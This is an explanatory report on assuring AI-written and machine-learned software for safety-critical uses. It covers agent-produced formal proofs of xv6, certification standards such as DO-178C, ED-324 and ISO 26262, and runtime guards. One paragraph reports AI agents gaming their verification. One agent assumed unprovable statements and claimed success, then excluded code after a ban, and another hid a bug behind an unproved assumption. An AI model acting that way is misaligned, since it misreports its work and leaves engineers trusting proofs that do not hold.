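Philipp's collection shows what agents can do outside a benchmark. AI wrote nearly all of its approximately 78,000 lines of code, and the tools proved 49,280 separate statements about it. For most of the code, they proved only that run-time errors could not occur, but they proved that a smaller part, including some standard encryption functions, computes the right result. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying by hand, but bases this on a single comparison, in which six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's time.

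The most impressive result so far is probably the verification of xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about the xv6 kernel, the central program that shares out memory, files and processor time. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million and other tools generated the rest. The project took 102 days. The hand proof of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took around 20 person-years, although the two projects proved different things.

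One of their theorems limits what can appear on the console when a user types certain commands. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few stated error messages. This holds no matter how the work of eight processor cores overlaps, and even if the power failed at any earlier moment.

The work exposed 11 faults in xv6, some of which would have been very hard to find by testing. One depended on two programs creating and deleting files at almost the same moment. Another was in the start-up code, which failed to switch on a processor feature that the kernel needed. Developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that has this feature on by default, whereas under the official specification it should be off by default.

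Kaashoek and Zeldovich still did much of the work. They designed the overall approach and gave the agents instructions totaling about three times the length of their paper. When the researchers had not fully understood a problem, the agents sometimes spent days adding partial results without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then had to discard that work and start again with a more precise goal.

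The agents were particularly useful when the software changed. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich altered and recompiled xv6, the compiler rearranged the machine code, which broke many proofs. An agent repaired them within several hours.

### What people still have to trust

To understand what the console theorem means, a reviewer has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line processor description that the organisation behind RISC-V had already adopted, but not the 1.3 million lines that the agents wrote for xv6. This is still a lot to read, and any mistake in it could make the proof misleading.

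Kaashoek and Zeldovich missed one such mistake for a while. Their theorem about recovery from power failures assumed that the system always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about whether files would survive a failure. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but they had not read all of it. They discovered the mistake when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

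The console theorem also has the same weakness as the bad sorting specification. It limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does produce output. One run is enough to rule out a kernel that never prints, but an autopilot would also need a proof that it always responds in time.

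Agents may also weaken the claim they were asked to prove. Philipp's agent couldn't prove some statements about an encryption routine, so it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding sections of code from the proof. One agent working on xv6 added an unproved assumption that hid a bug. Engineers therefore need to stop agents from changing the specification, and to list every assumption behind the finished proof. Ye and colleagues' grader rejects unapproved assumptions automatically.

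The compiler can also introduce errors. Philipp's proofs are about source code, and the compiler that translated it is not verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided this by proving their theorems about the compiled machine code. Another solution is to prove that the compiler always translates correctly. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes an AI system that generated a large proof of this kind under a user's guidance.

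The proof checker is a smaller worry because it is short and many unrelated projects depend on it. An agent later translated the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, so two different checkers have accepted versions of the proof.

Hardware is harder to deal with because a proof can only be about a mathematical model of the processor. The official RISC-V model contained an error that let one core restore a memory setting another core had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the error because it made part of their proof impossible. If the model had instead left out troublesome behavior that real chips have, the proof would have been easier and might have been wrong about those chips. They also compared their model with recorded results from an emulator and two RISC-V processor designs, so the proof relies partly on testing.

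### Guaranteed safe AI

The sorting proof shows that the altitude-hold program orders its readings correctly. It doesn't show that the aircraft stays at the right altitude. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying proof to what an AI system does in the world. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
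- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

For the autopilot, the world model would cover the aircraft, the wind and the sensors. The specification might allow the aircraft to stray more than 100 feet at most once in a billion hours, and the verifier would have to prove that the autopilot meets this limit in the model. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works. For example, the AI could propose a flight path, and the aircraft would follow it only if the verifier proved the path safe.

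The guarantee can be no better than the world model. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An autopilot that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. To keep the risk from errors in the model below 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Neither a proof about the model nor any practical number of test flights could establish that ε is that small, so engineers would need very good physical reasons to believe it.

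One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If nobody can predict what another pilot will do, the model can allow for a range of actions, and the verifier can prove that the aircraft is safe whichever one that pilot chooses. This works when the range is narrow enough, but if the model allows the other pilot to do anything at all, there may be no flight path that is safe in every case.

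They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI would only have to predict the results of the plan it chose, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Conclusions from Waymo's injury record require only fairly weak assumptions, but evidence about much rarer failures nearly always depends on stronger ones, and it is better to write these down so that others can criticise them.

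Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere, but object that it covers only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering: the description of the environment, the safety requirements and the verification. They accept that it may include the other steps implicitly, but want explicit attention to hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the hardest and most failure-prone steps.

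The original proposal partly anticipates this objection. It requires the world model to include all the system's potential effects that are relevant to safety, which would require something like hazard analysis. It also says that society should ideally decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable. But the objection still seems right, because a verifier can't tell whether engineers have left a hazard out of the model.

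Progress since 2024 has mainly helped with the verifier. The xv6 project has the same three parts: the computer is the world, the permitted console output is the specification, and Rocq is the verifier. Its world is unusually easy to describe because people designed the processor and published its rules. Even that description contained an error, and there are no comparable published rules for how wind, patients or other drivers behave.

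### Requirements that nobody writes down

Shaw gives an old example of how a program can follow its specification and still cause an accident. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, partly by opening a valve that added a catalyst. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought the phrase meant the settings in the software, including the position of the valve. A fault occurred just after the valve opened, so the computer left it open and the reactor overheated.

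A proof would not have prevented this. An AI could have proved that the software never moves the valve after a fault, and the checker would have accepted the proof.

Shaw argues that AI makes such misunderstandings more likely, because models learn only from what people have recorded, which she calls "digital shadows" of reality. When a chemical company she visited moved its operators into a central control room, it found that they had relied on smells and sounds around the plant to anticipate problems. No document listed these signs, so a model trained on the company's records could not have included them in a specification.

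However, people made the reactor mistake, and an AI with good records might have asked what "controlled variables" meant. AI can also help engineers find what they failed to specify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave an agent a rough specification and told it to attempt a proof they expected to fail. The point where the proof failed showed them which cases they had overlooked. Writing a specification can reveal problems even without a proof. When they described what xv6's command for stopping a program should do, they noticed that stopping program number zero would kill some unrelated program later. This behavior broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but it was plainly unwanted.

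These methods find requirements that somebody recognises as soon as they see the problem, but are less likely to find one that depends, for example, on the smell of oil in a particular corridor.

Shaw recommends recording where each claim about a system comes from and how much confidence it deserves, instead of treating the specification as complete. An autopilot's record might include a proof that it sorts altimeter readings correctly, test data on how often altimeters fail, and an expert's judgement that pilots will notice a warning light. A regulator could then see that the proof supports only the claim about sorting.

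### Why proof suits code better than perception

AI-written code is well suited to proof because every instruction has a defined meaning and engineers can often specify what the program should do. Learned perception usually has no such specification, so a verifier can prove only limited properties of a neural network that finds runways.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difference with a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. It suggests extracting some of what a model has learned and turning it into verified code. This could work well for altitude hold. Instead of training a network, engineers could ask an AI for an ordinary program and a proof that it keeps a modelled aircraft within 100 feet of its set altitude. It wouldn't work for finding the runway, because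 even an AI that could write the program would have no definition of a runway to prove it against.

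## What do assurance standards demand of learned software and of AI checkers?

Development assurance for conventional flight software follows written standards that list what developers must do and what records they must keep. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles.

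*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the principle behind ISO 26262, which is that the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable if developers work with enough rigour. The software parts of the other two standards follow much the same principle. Developers don't have to measure the finished program's error rate, but the prescribed methods assume that people wrote the program from a specification and can read its code.

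### Integrity levels and traceability

In aviation, engineers assess how severe the consequences of each failure would be, and the worst consequence sets the software's level. DO-178C lists the objectives developers must meet at that level.

| Level | Worst consequence of failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and conditions |
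| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |

Independence means that someone other than the developer must check the work. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it requires independence for six times as many objectives. The largest difference in content is between levels C and D. At level D, verifiers test the program against its high-level requirements, but nobody has to review the source code or show which parts of it the tests ran.

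DO-178C also requires traceability, which means that engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check that code, and the results of those tests (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*). If the altitude-hold program has to ignore an altimeter that disagrees with the others by more than 200 feet, an auditor can trace that requirement to a few lines of code and a test with one bad altimeter. The auditor can also trace each line of code back to a requirement, and any line without one shouldn't be there.

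IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. Its tables rate techniques at each level, with ratings such as "recommended" or "highly recommended". Developers who skip a highly recommended technique have to justify the decision. Running every statement in tests is rated only "recommended" at SIL 1, while at SIL 4 the standard highly recommends the same three kinds of coverage as DO-178C's level A. The safety assessor can be an independent person in the same department at SIL 1, but must come from an independent organisation at SIL 4.

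ISO 26262 similarly sets levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the 2011 edition, ranging from coding rules to fault injection.

IEC 61508 does not forbid AI, though people sometimes cite it as doing so. The 2010 edition rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This entry covers the use of AI to predict and correct a system's own faults while it runs, not learned components such as a network that recognises pedestrians. Even for fault correction, developers can use a technique that is "not recommended" if they explain why. The obstacle to learned components is the rest of the standard, which requires specifications,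 design reviews and code analysis.

### What structural coverage measures

Structural coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests have run. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that never ran. That code may lack a test or a requirement, or it may serve no purpose.

Suppose a program warns pilots that they are too close to the ground. Condition A is that the aircraft is low, B is that it is sinking fast, and C is that the pilot has pressed the test button. The program sounds the warning if (A and B) or C is true.

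- **Statement coverage** requires the tests to run every statement. One test in which the warning sounds is enough.
- **Decision coverage** requires the whole decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests.

| Test | A: low | B: sinking fast | C: button pressed | Warning | What the test shows |
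|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds | The basis for tests 2 and 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent | Only A differs from test 1, so A matters |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent | Only B differs from test 1, so B matters |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds | Only C differs from test 3, so C matters |

If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", any one of the conditions would set off the warning. Test 1 and a test with all three conditions false would give full decision coverage without revealing the mistake. Test 2 reveals it, because the warning sounds while the aircraft is high. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

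Tests that fully cover the code can still miss a fault in conventional software. If the programmer forgot the test button, the first three tests would fully cover the remaining code. Only a test written from the requirement for the button would reveal the omission.

### Why coverage says little about a neural network

The program that runs a simple neural network is very short. For each unit, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Apart from its loops, the program's only decision is whether the total is negative. That decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage does.

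In the two-unit network from the proof example, y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁), setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 makes the first unit's total 1 and the second's −1. This one input runs every statement and takes the decision both ways, so it gives 100 per cent coverage on all three measures. A runway-finding network may have millions of units, and almost any picture will make some totals positive and others negative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give full coverage of a neural network.

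The result would be the same if the weights were random numbers or came from a network trained to identify birds. Coverage figures show whether the tests have exercised the warning program's rule for when to warn, because that rule is in the code. The neural network's code only does arithmetic, and its rule for recognising a runway is somewhere in the weights, so coverage figures don't show whether the tests have exercised it.

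Salay and Czarnecki mention newer measures of what happens inside the network, such as neuron coverage, which counts how many units the tests have activated. The two-unit network needs two inputs to activate both units, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a large network, the measure can suggest further tests. But engineers can't trace a unit to a requirement, so when no test has activated it, they can't tell whether they need another test or have found unintended behaviour.

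### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods developers could still use without a specification or without readable code. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones.

| What developers have | Verification methods they can still use | Testing methods they can still use |
|---|---|---|
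| Readable implementation, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network trained to hold altitude belongs in the second row. Its developers have a specification and can test against it, but they cannot use about three quarters of the verification methods, such as code inspection. The runway-finding network is harder to verify than software in either row because it has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. The scores count only whether developers can apply a method, not whether the results would be informative.

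ISO 26262 also treats every failed test as serious. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this is hard for a learned component to satisfy, because it usually gets some test cases wrong. The standard tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures because parts wear out, but it does not tolerate known software errors because programmers can fix them. Retraining a network to correct its error on one picture, however, may make it misread another.

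They would keep the standard's approach but also require developers of learned components to justify using machine learning at all, write down as much of the specification as they can, and check why the network passed or failed its tests. This last check could catch a runway network that relies on banks of ploughed snow, but only if engineers can find out what the network relies on.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-aircraft company Xwing, would treat a learned component more like hardware, estimating its probability of failure without trying to explain its inner layers. A separate quality or certification team keeps a set of test data that the developers never see. The engineers then make the estimate with a statistical method that searches the declared operating conditions efficiently. In their landing system, the network doesn't operate the controls directly,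 and conventional software monitors its output.

This approach has the advantage of evaluating the component that will fly. Keeping the test data separate is a sensible way to make the check independent, but the estimate applies only to the declared conditions.

### When an AI system does the checking

DO-178C requires tool qualification when a software tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify it. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

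A company can therefore use an unqualified model to write flight software, as long as it does all the reviews and tests that the standard requires. It can also use one as an extra reviewer. But to replace a required human review with the model's, it has to qualify the model.

DO-178C has three criteria for deciding how strictly to qualify a tool, and DO-330 has five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest.

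| Criterion | What the tool does | AI example | Qualification level for software at levels A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces part of the flight software and could insert an error | A model whose code goes into the aircraft without the usual verification | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | Automates a check that could miss an error, and its result also justifies leaving out some other activity | A model whose code review lets engineers drop some of the tests | 4, 4, 5, 5 |
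| 3 | Automates a check and could miss an error | A model that only replaces a human code reviewer | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

A language model could not realistically meet the first criterion for level A software, because its developers would have to build it about as rigorously as the flight software, including tracing its requirements to its implementation. The second criterion is also difficult at levels A and B, because qualification level 4 requires some evidence of how the tool's developers specified and verified it.

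Qualification level 5 looks much more achievable, because the company doesn't need to know how the tool was developed. The company specifies what the tool has to do and in what environment, then shows that the tool does it. This is essentially black-box evaluation, and engineers use it to qualify commercial analysis tools whose source code they have never seen.

When a language model is used as a checker, the hard part is writing its requirements. A conventional analysis tool might be required to report every variable that a program reads before giving it a value. Engineers can define that requirement precisely and write test cases for it. A language model doing a human code reviewer's job has to judge whether the code does what its requirement means, and no list of test cases could show that the model will always judge this correctly.

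The company could give the model a narrower job, such as checking that the program never divides by zero. But a conventional analysis tool can often do this with fixed rules, so a language model is easiest to qualify for the jobs where it offers the least advantage. Qualifying the model for a stated detection rate would be more useful. If the model caught all of 300 representative planted faults, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults of those kinds. DO-330 doesn't set a detection rate, however, so the company would have to persuade the regulator that a 1 per cent miss rate was low enough.

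DO-178C doesn't require anyone to measure how many faults a human reviewer misses, so a model could catch more faults than the person it replaces and still fail to qualify. Caution is still justified, because a company would probably use the same model to review every program on every aircraft, and a type of fault that the model misses could go undetected in all of them.

DO-178C's rules on independence allow a tool to do the equivalent of an independent person's verification. Read literally, this might let a second copy of the model that wrote the code count as an independent reviewer. But the copy would tend to miss the same faults as the original, so its review would not serve the purpose of the rule.

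Qualification also applies to a specific version of a tool in a specific environment. If a provider updates a model that it runs on its own servers, the company using the model has to work out what changed and possibly qualify it again. Using a fixed copy with fixed settings would be safer.

When a model writes formal proofs, the company can avoid most of these difficulties by qualifying the proof checker rather than the model. The checker has a clear requirement, which is to reject every invalid proof.

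ISO 26262 classifies a software tool by whether an error in it could introduce a fault or leave one undetected, and by how likely the developers are to notice the error. An AI reviewer whose mistakes nobody would notice falls into the most demanding class. When a tool in that class is used on ASIL D software, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

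These rules were not written with language models in mind, and both ISO and EASA are working on AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project that promotes the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft ISO 22440 with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* presents trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the agency's rulemaking.

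### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's main addition to the traditional process is learning assurance. In the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, this essentially means planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements, handle new inputs and tolerate small disturbances. EASA describes the objectives in a concept paper that applicants can use to prepare for approval, but the paper is not yet definitive guidance.

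For the runway-finding network, learning assurance would go roughly as follows.

1. The engineers define the conditions in which the network has to work, such as types of runway, weather and light, and write requirements for its performance.
2. They write requirements for the data and check that it is accurate, complete, correctly labelled and representative of those conditions.
3. They train the network before the aircraft enters service and record the data, settings and software, so that an auditor can trace how they produced it.
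4. They test it on data they didn't use for training, check its response to small disturbances, and set a numerical bound on how much worse it could do on new inputs.
5. They convert it to run on the flight computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test it again as part of the complete system.

The fifth step matters because a flight computer has much less memory and processing power than the computers used for training. Engineers may have to store each weight with fewer digits or remove parts of the network, and either change could alter some of the network's outputs.

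The second step could prevent the network from relying on banks of ploughed snow, but only if somebody thinks to require pictures of snowy runways without them.

EASA will at first accept only learned components below levels A and B, trained by supervised learning (from examples labelled with the right answers) before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a component doesn't qualify for a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that these might be for systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

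### The draft standard ED-324

The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the August 2025 draft covered only supervised models that don't adapt in service, and only up to level C. It left out information security and human factors. A later edition will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

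The level C limit excludes most of the functions that make learned components so difficult. If a wrong runway position could cause a crash, an aircraft that relied on the network alone would need the network to meet level A. Level C might be acceptable if the network only gave pilots advice they could check, and a mistake could at worst significantly reduce the safety margin.

The standard has also taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's target slipped from December 2025 to June 2026 in the August 2025 presentation, and its *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists reports on reinforcement learning and example applications for June 2027. Until ED-324 is published, applicants have to agree with the regulator case by case on the evidence.

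The FAA has already agreed on how evidence about one learned component could show compliance with its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the component, a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that required a lot of computing. As evidence, Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results.

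The project was deliberately easy. The function was at level D, where DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or a review of the source code. The original algorithm can also serve as a test oracle if it gives the right answers. The agreement shows that a learned component can fit into the existing process when the standard requires little more than black-box testing, but it doesn't show how to certify one at level A.

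### European rules and ISO standards

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to manage risks, govern their data, keep technical records, provide for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in the supply of electricity or water, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

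The high-risk duties don't apply directly to aviation or road vehicles, but the EU has to take those duties into account when it writes the safety rules for each sector. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety and eventually to support AI in other parts of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

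EASA is also extending its technical guidance to explore systems that ED-324 does not yet cover. In June 2026 it published a proposed third edition of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules, and advanced automation that may operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in 2024. It adapts the approach of ISO 26262 to AI and gives guidance on safety requirements, training data, testing, monitoring in use, and the argument that the AI system is safe enough. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a provisional document that ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

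ISO and IEC also published a general technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure the first class with existing safety standards. For the second, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. For the third, nobody has yet identified such methods. A decision tree that a person can check by hand might belong in the first class, and a large neural network in the second or third, depending on its use.

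TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that runs inside a safety system from AI that helps people develop one. An AI code reviewer belongs to the second group. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but doesn't set requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, that would set them. The June 2026 ELISA presentation still listed it as a draft.

### Whether a careful process shows a low failure rate

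The August 2025 presentation on ED-324 describes the standard as a cautious, incremental route to approval. The level C limit keeps learned components away from the most dangerous functions, and the ban on learning in service means the aircraft carries the version engineers tested. The existing system-level safety standards still apply, and developers still have to analyse the hazards.

The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the resulting component too little. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model itself and show that the deployed version meets them. These requirements would cover the model's accuracy, its expected error and the confidence in that estimate, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and its behavior outside its intended conditions. Applicants would also have to show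 that the data covers the full range of valid inputs.

The National Academies committee acknowledges that governments have made meaningful progress on AI guidance, but finds that this guidance alone can't meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. It calls for new standards, regulations and testing methods.

This criticism is largely right, because the good safety record of conventional flight software doesn't carry over to learned components. A company can label its data carefully, document every training run and still produce a network that fails in falling snow. Compliance with ED-324 would show that the company followed a sensible process, but nobody yet knows how low a failure rate that process tends to produce.

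Engineers still need process evidence to interpret a test result. For example, if some of the test pictures were also in the training data, the network might have memorised them, and its score would be too high. Engineers could discover this from the data records, but not from the score. The FAA's preferred measurements also depend on such records.

The ED-324 presentation also describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, much as one would describe conventional software, but it defines safety in machine learning by performance thresholds and acceptable error. A network that locates runways might therefore count as correct if it places the runway within 5 metres in 99.9 per cent of test cases. The safety case would then have to explain why the allowed errors, one in 1,000, don't endanger the aircraft.

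The strongest argument for the level C limit is that service experience can show fairly quickly whether failures are rare enough. A major failure condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, so 300,000 hours without one would support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly that many hours in about five weeks. The same fleet would need ten years to support the rate required for level B and 1,000 years for level A. But five weeks in summer wouldn't show how the network performs in snow, so a regulator should ask for at least a full year of service with unchanged software.

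## Can a system be assured when its learned component cannot?

A learned component that meets only level C may still be usable in a more critical function if engineers add a runtime guard. The guard is a simpler, strongly assured component that checks the learned component during operation and overrides it when necessary. The engineers then have to show that the guard keeps the aircraft safe whatever the learned component does, which can be much easier than showing that the learned component is safe.

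Aviation guidelines already suggest that a conventional software system can meet a higher assurance level than one of its components. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a level C component that performs a function and a level A monitor that checks it can together meet level A. If regulators extend this rule to learned components, ED-324's level C limit will exclude fewer functions than it first appears to.

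### A guard for a learned flight controller

The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the usual design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues described the "Simplex architecture" for control systems. A high-performance controller that nobody can fully assure normally runs the system, and a simple, highly assured controller takes over if the first behaves incorrectly. ASTM International, a standards organisation, adapted the design for aircraft in standard F3269. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), is mainly for drones but may also suit crewed aircraft.

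Suppose a neural network holds an aircraft's altitude. Engineers could design a guard for it as follows, with illustrative figures.

1. **Define the safe region.** The aircraft has to stay within 100 feet of the selected altitude. ASTM counts any violation of such a limit as a failure of the whole guarded system.
2. **Choose a backup controller.** A conventional program levels the aircraft off and returns it to the selected altitude. It can fly less smoothly than the network, but it has to work everywhere the network operates.
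3. **Work out how much room the backup needs.** The sensors, monitor and switch together take half a second to respond, and the backup can then reduce the climb rate by 8 feet per second every second. An aircraft climbing at v feet per second rises 0.5v feet during the delay and another v²/16 feet before it levels off.
4. **Set the trigger.** If the aircraft is e feet above the selected altitude, the monitor switches to the backup when e + 0.5v + v²/16 reaches 100. A matching rule covers descents.
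5. **Check the sensor data.** An input manager compares the altimeters with one another, and with the measured climb rate, before the monitor uses them.
6. **Prove that the guard works.** The engineers prove that the monitor always triggers in time and that the backup then keeps the aircraft within 100 feet. They develop every part of the guard to the level that the function requires.
7. **Decide when to hand back control.** If the network regained control just inside the trigger, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. The monitor could wait until the aircraft is level and within 30 feet of the selected altitude.

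At a climb rate of 20 feet per second, the backup needs 35 feet, so it takes over when the aircraft is 65 feet above the selected altitude. At 40 feet per second, it needs 120 feet, so it has to take over while the aircraft is still 20 feet below that altitude.

These triggers are slightly too late, because the network might pull the nose up during the half-second delay. If the network could increase the climb rate as quickly as the backup can reduce it, the backup would need 47 feet instead of 35 at a climb rate of 20 feet per second. The engineers have to allow for the worst command the network could give in that half-second, but they don't need to know why it would give that command. The guard is also a small program with a clear specification, so an AI system could write it along with a proof that a proof checker can check.

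### A complex channel beside a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby calculated how much a simple, well-verified component adds to a complex one. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might have been able to make that claim.

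Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³, the system fails on at most one demand in 10 million. The argument is short.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
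2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the current demand is. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on this demand says nothing about whether B has a fault, so the two probabilities multiply.

The miss rates of two similar AI checkers can't be multiplied like this, because the same hard input may defeat both. The multiplication works for A and B because a hard input that makes A fail doesn't affect whether B contains a fault. If B does contain one, the bound assumes that B fails every time A does.

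This makes black-box testing much more useful. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand by testing the whole system would take 30 million failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence, while showing 10⁻⁴ for A takes 30,000. The evidence for B comes from its simplicity and formal proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

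The result depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other.
- B is perfect only if it never fails dangerously in use. A proof that B meets a mistaken specification doesn't make it perfect.
- The value of p_A applies to real conditions. If A is the runway-finding network that fails on one winter approach in twenty, the bound that winter is 5 × 10⁻⁵.
- Hardware failures need a separate calculation.
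- Nothing makes both channels fail together, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements.

To relax the last assumption, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for common causes, which makes the bound roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. The bound is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times the product alone, and a better guard would hardly reduce it.

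Assessors also don't know p_A and p_B exactly. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, addresses this problem. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of its results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻³ can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷.

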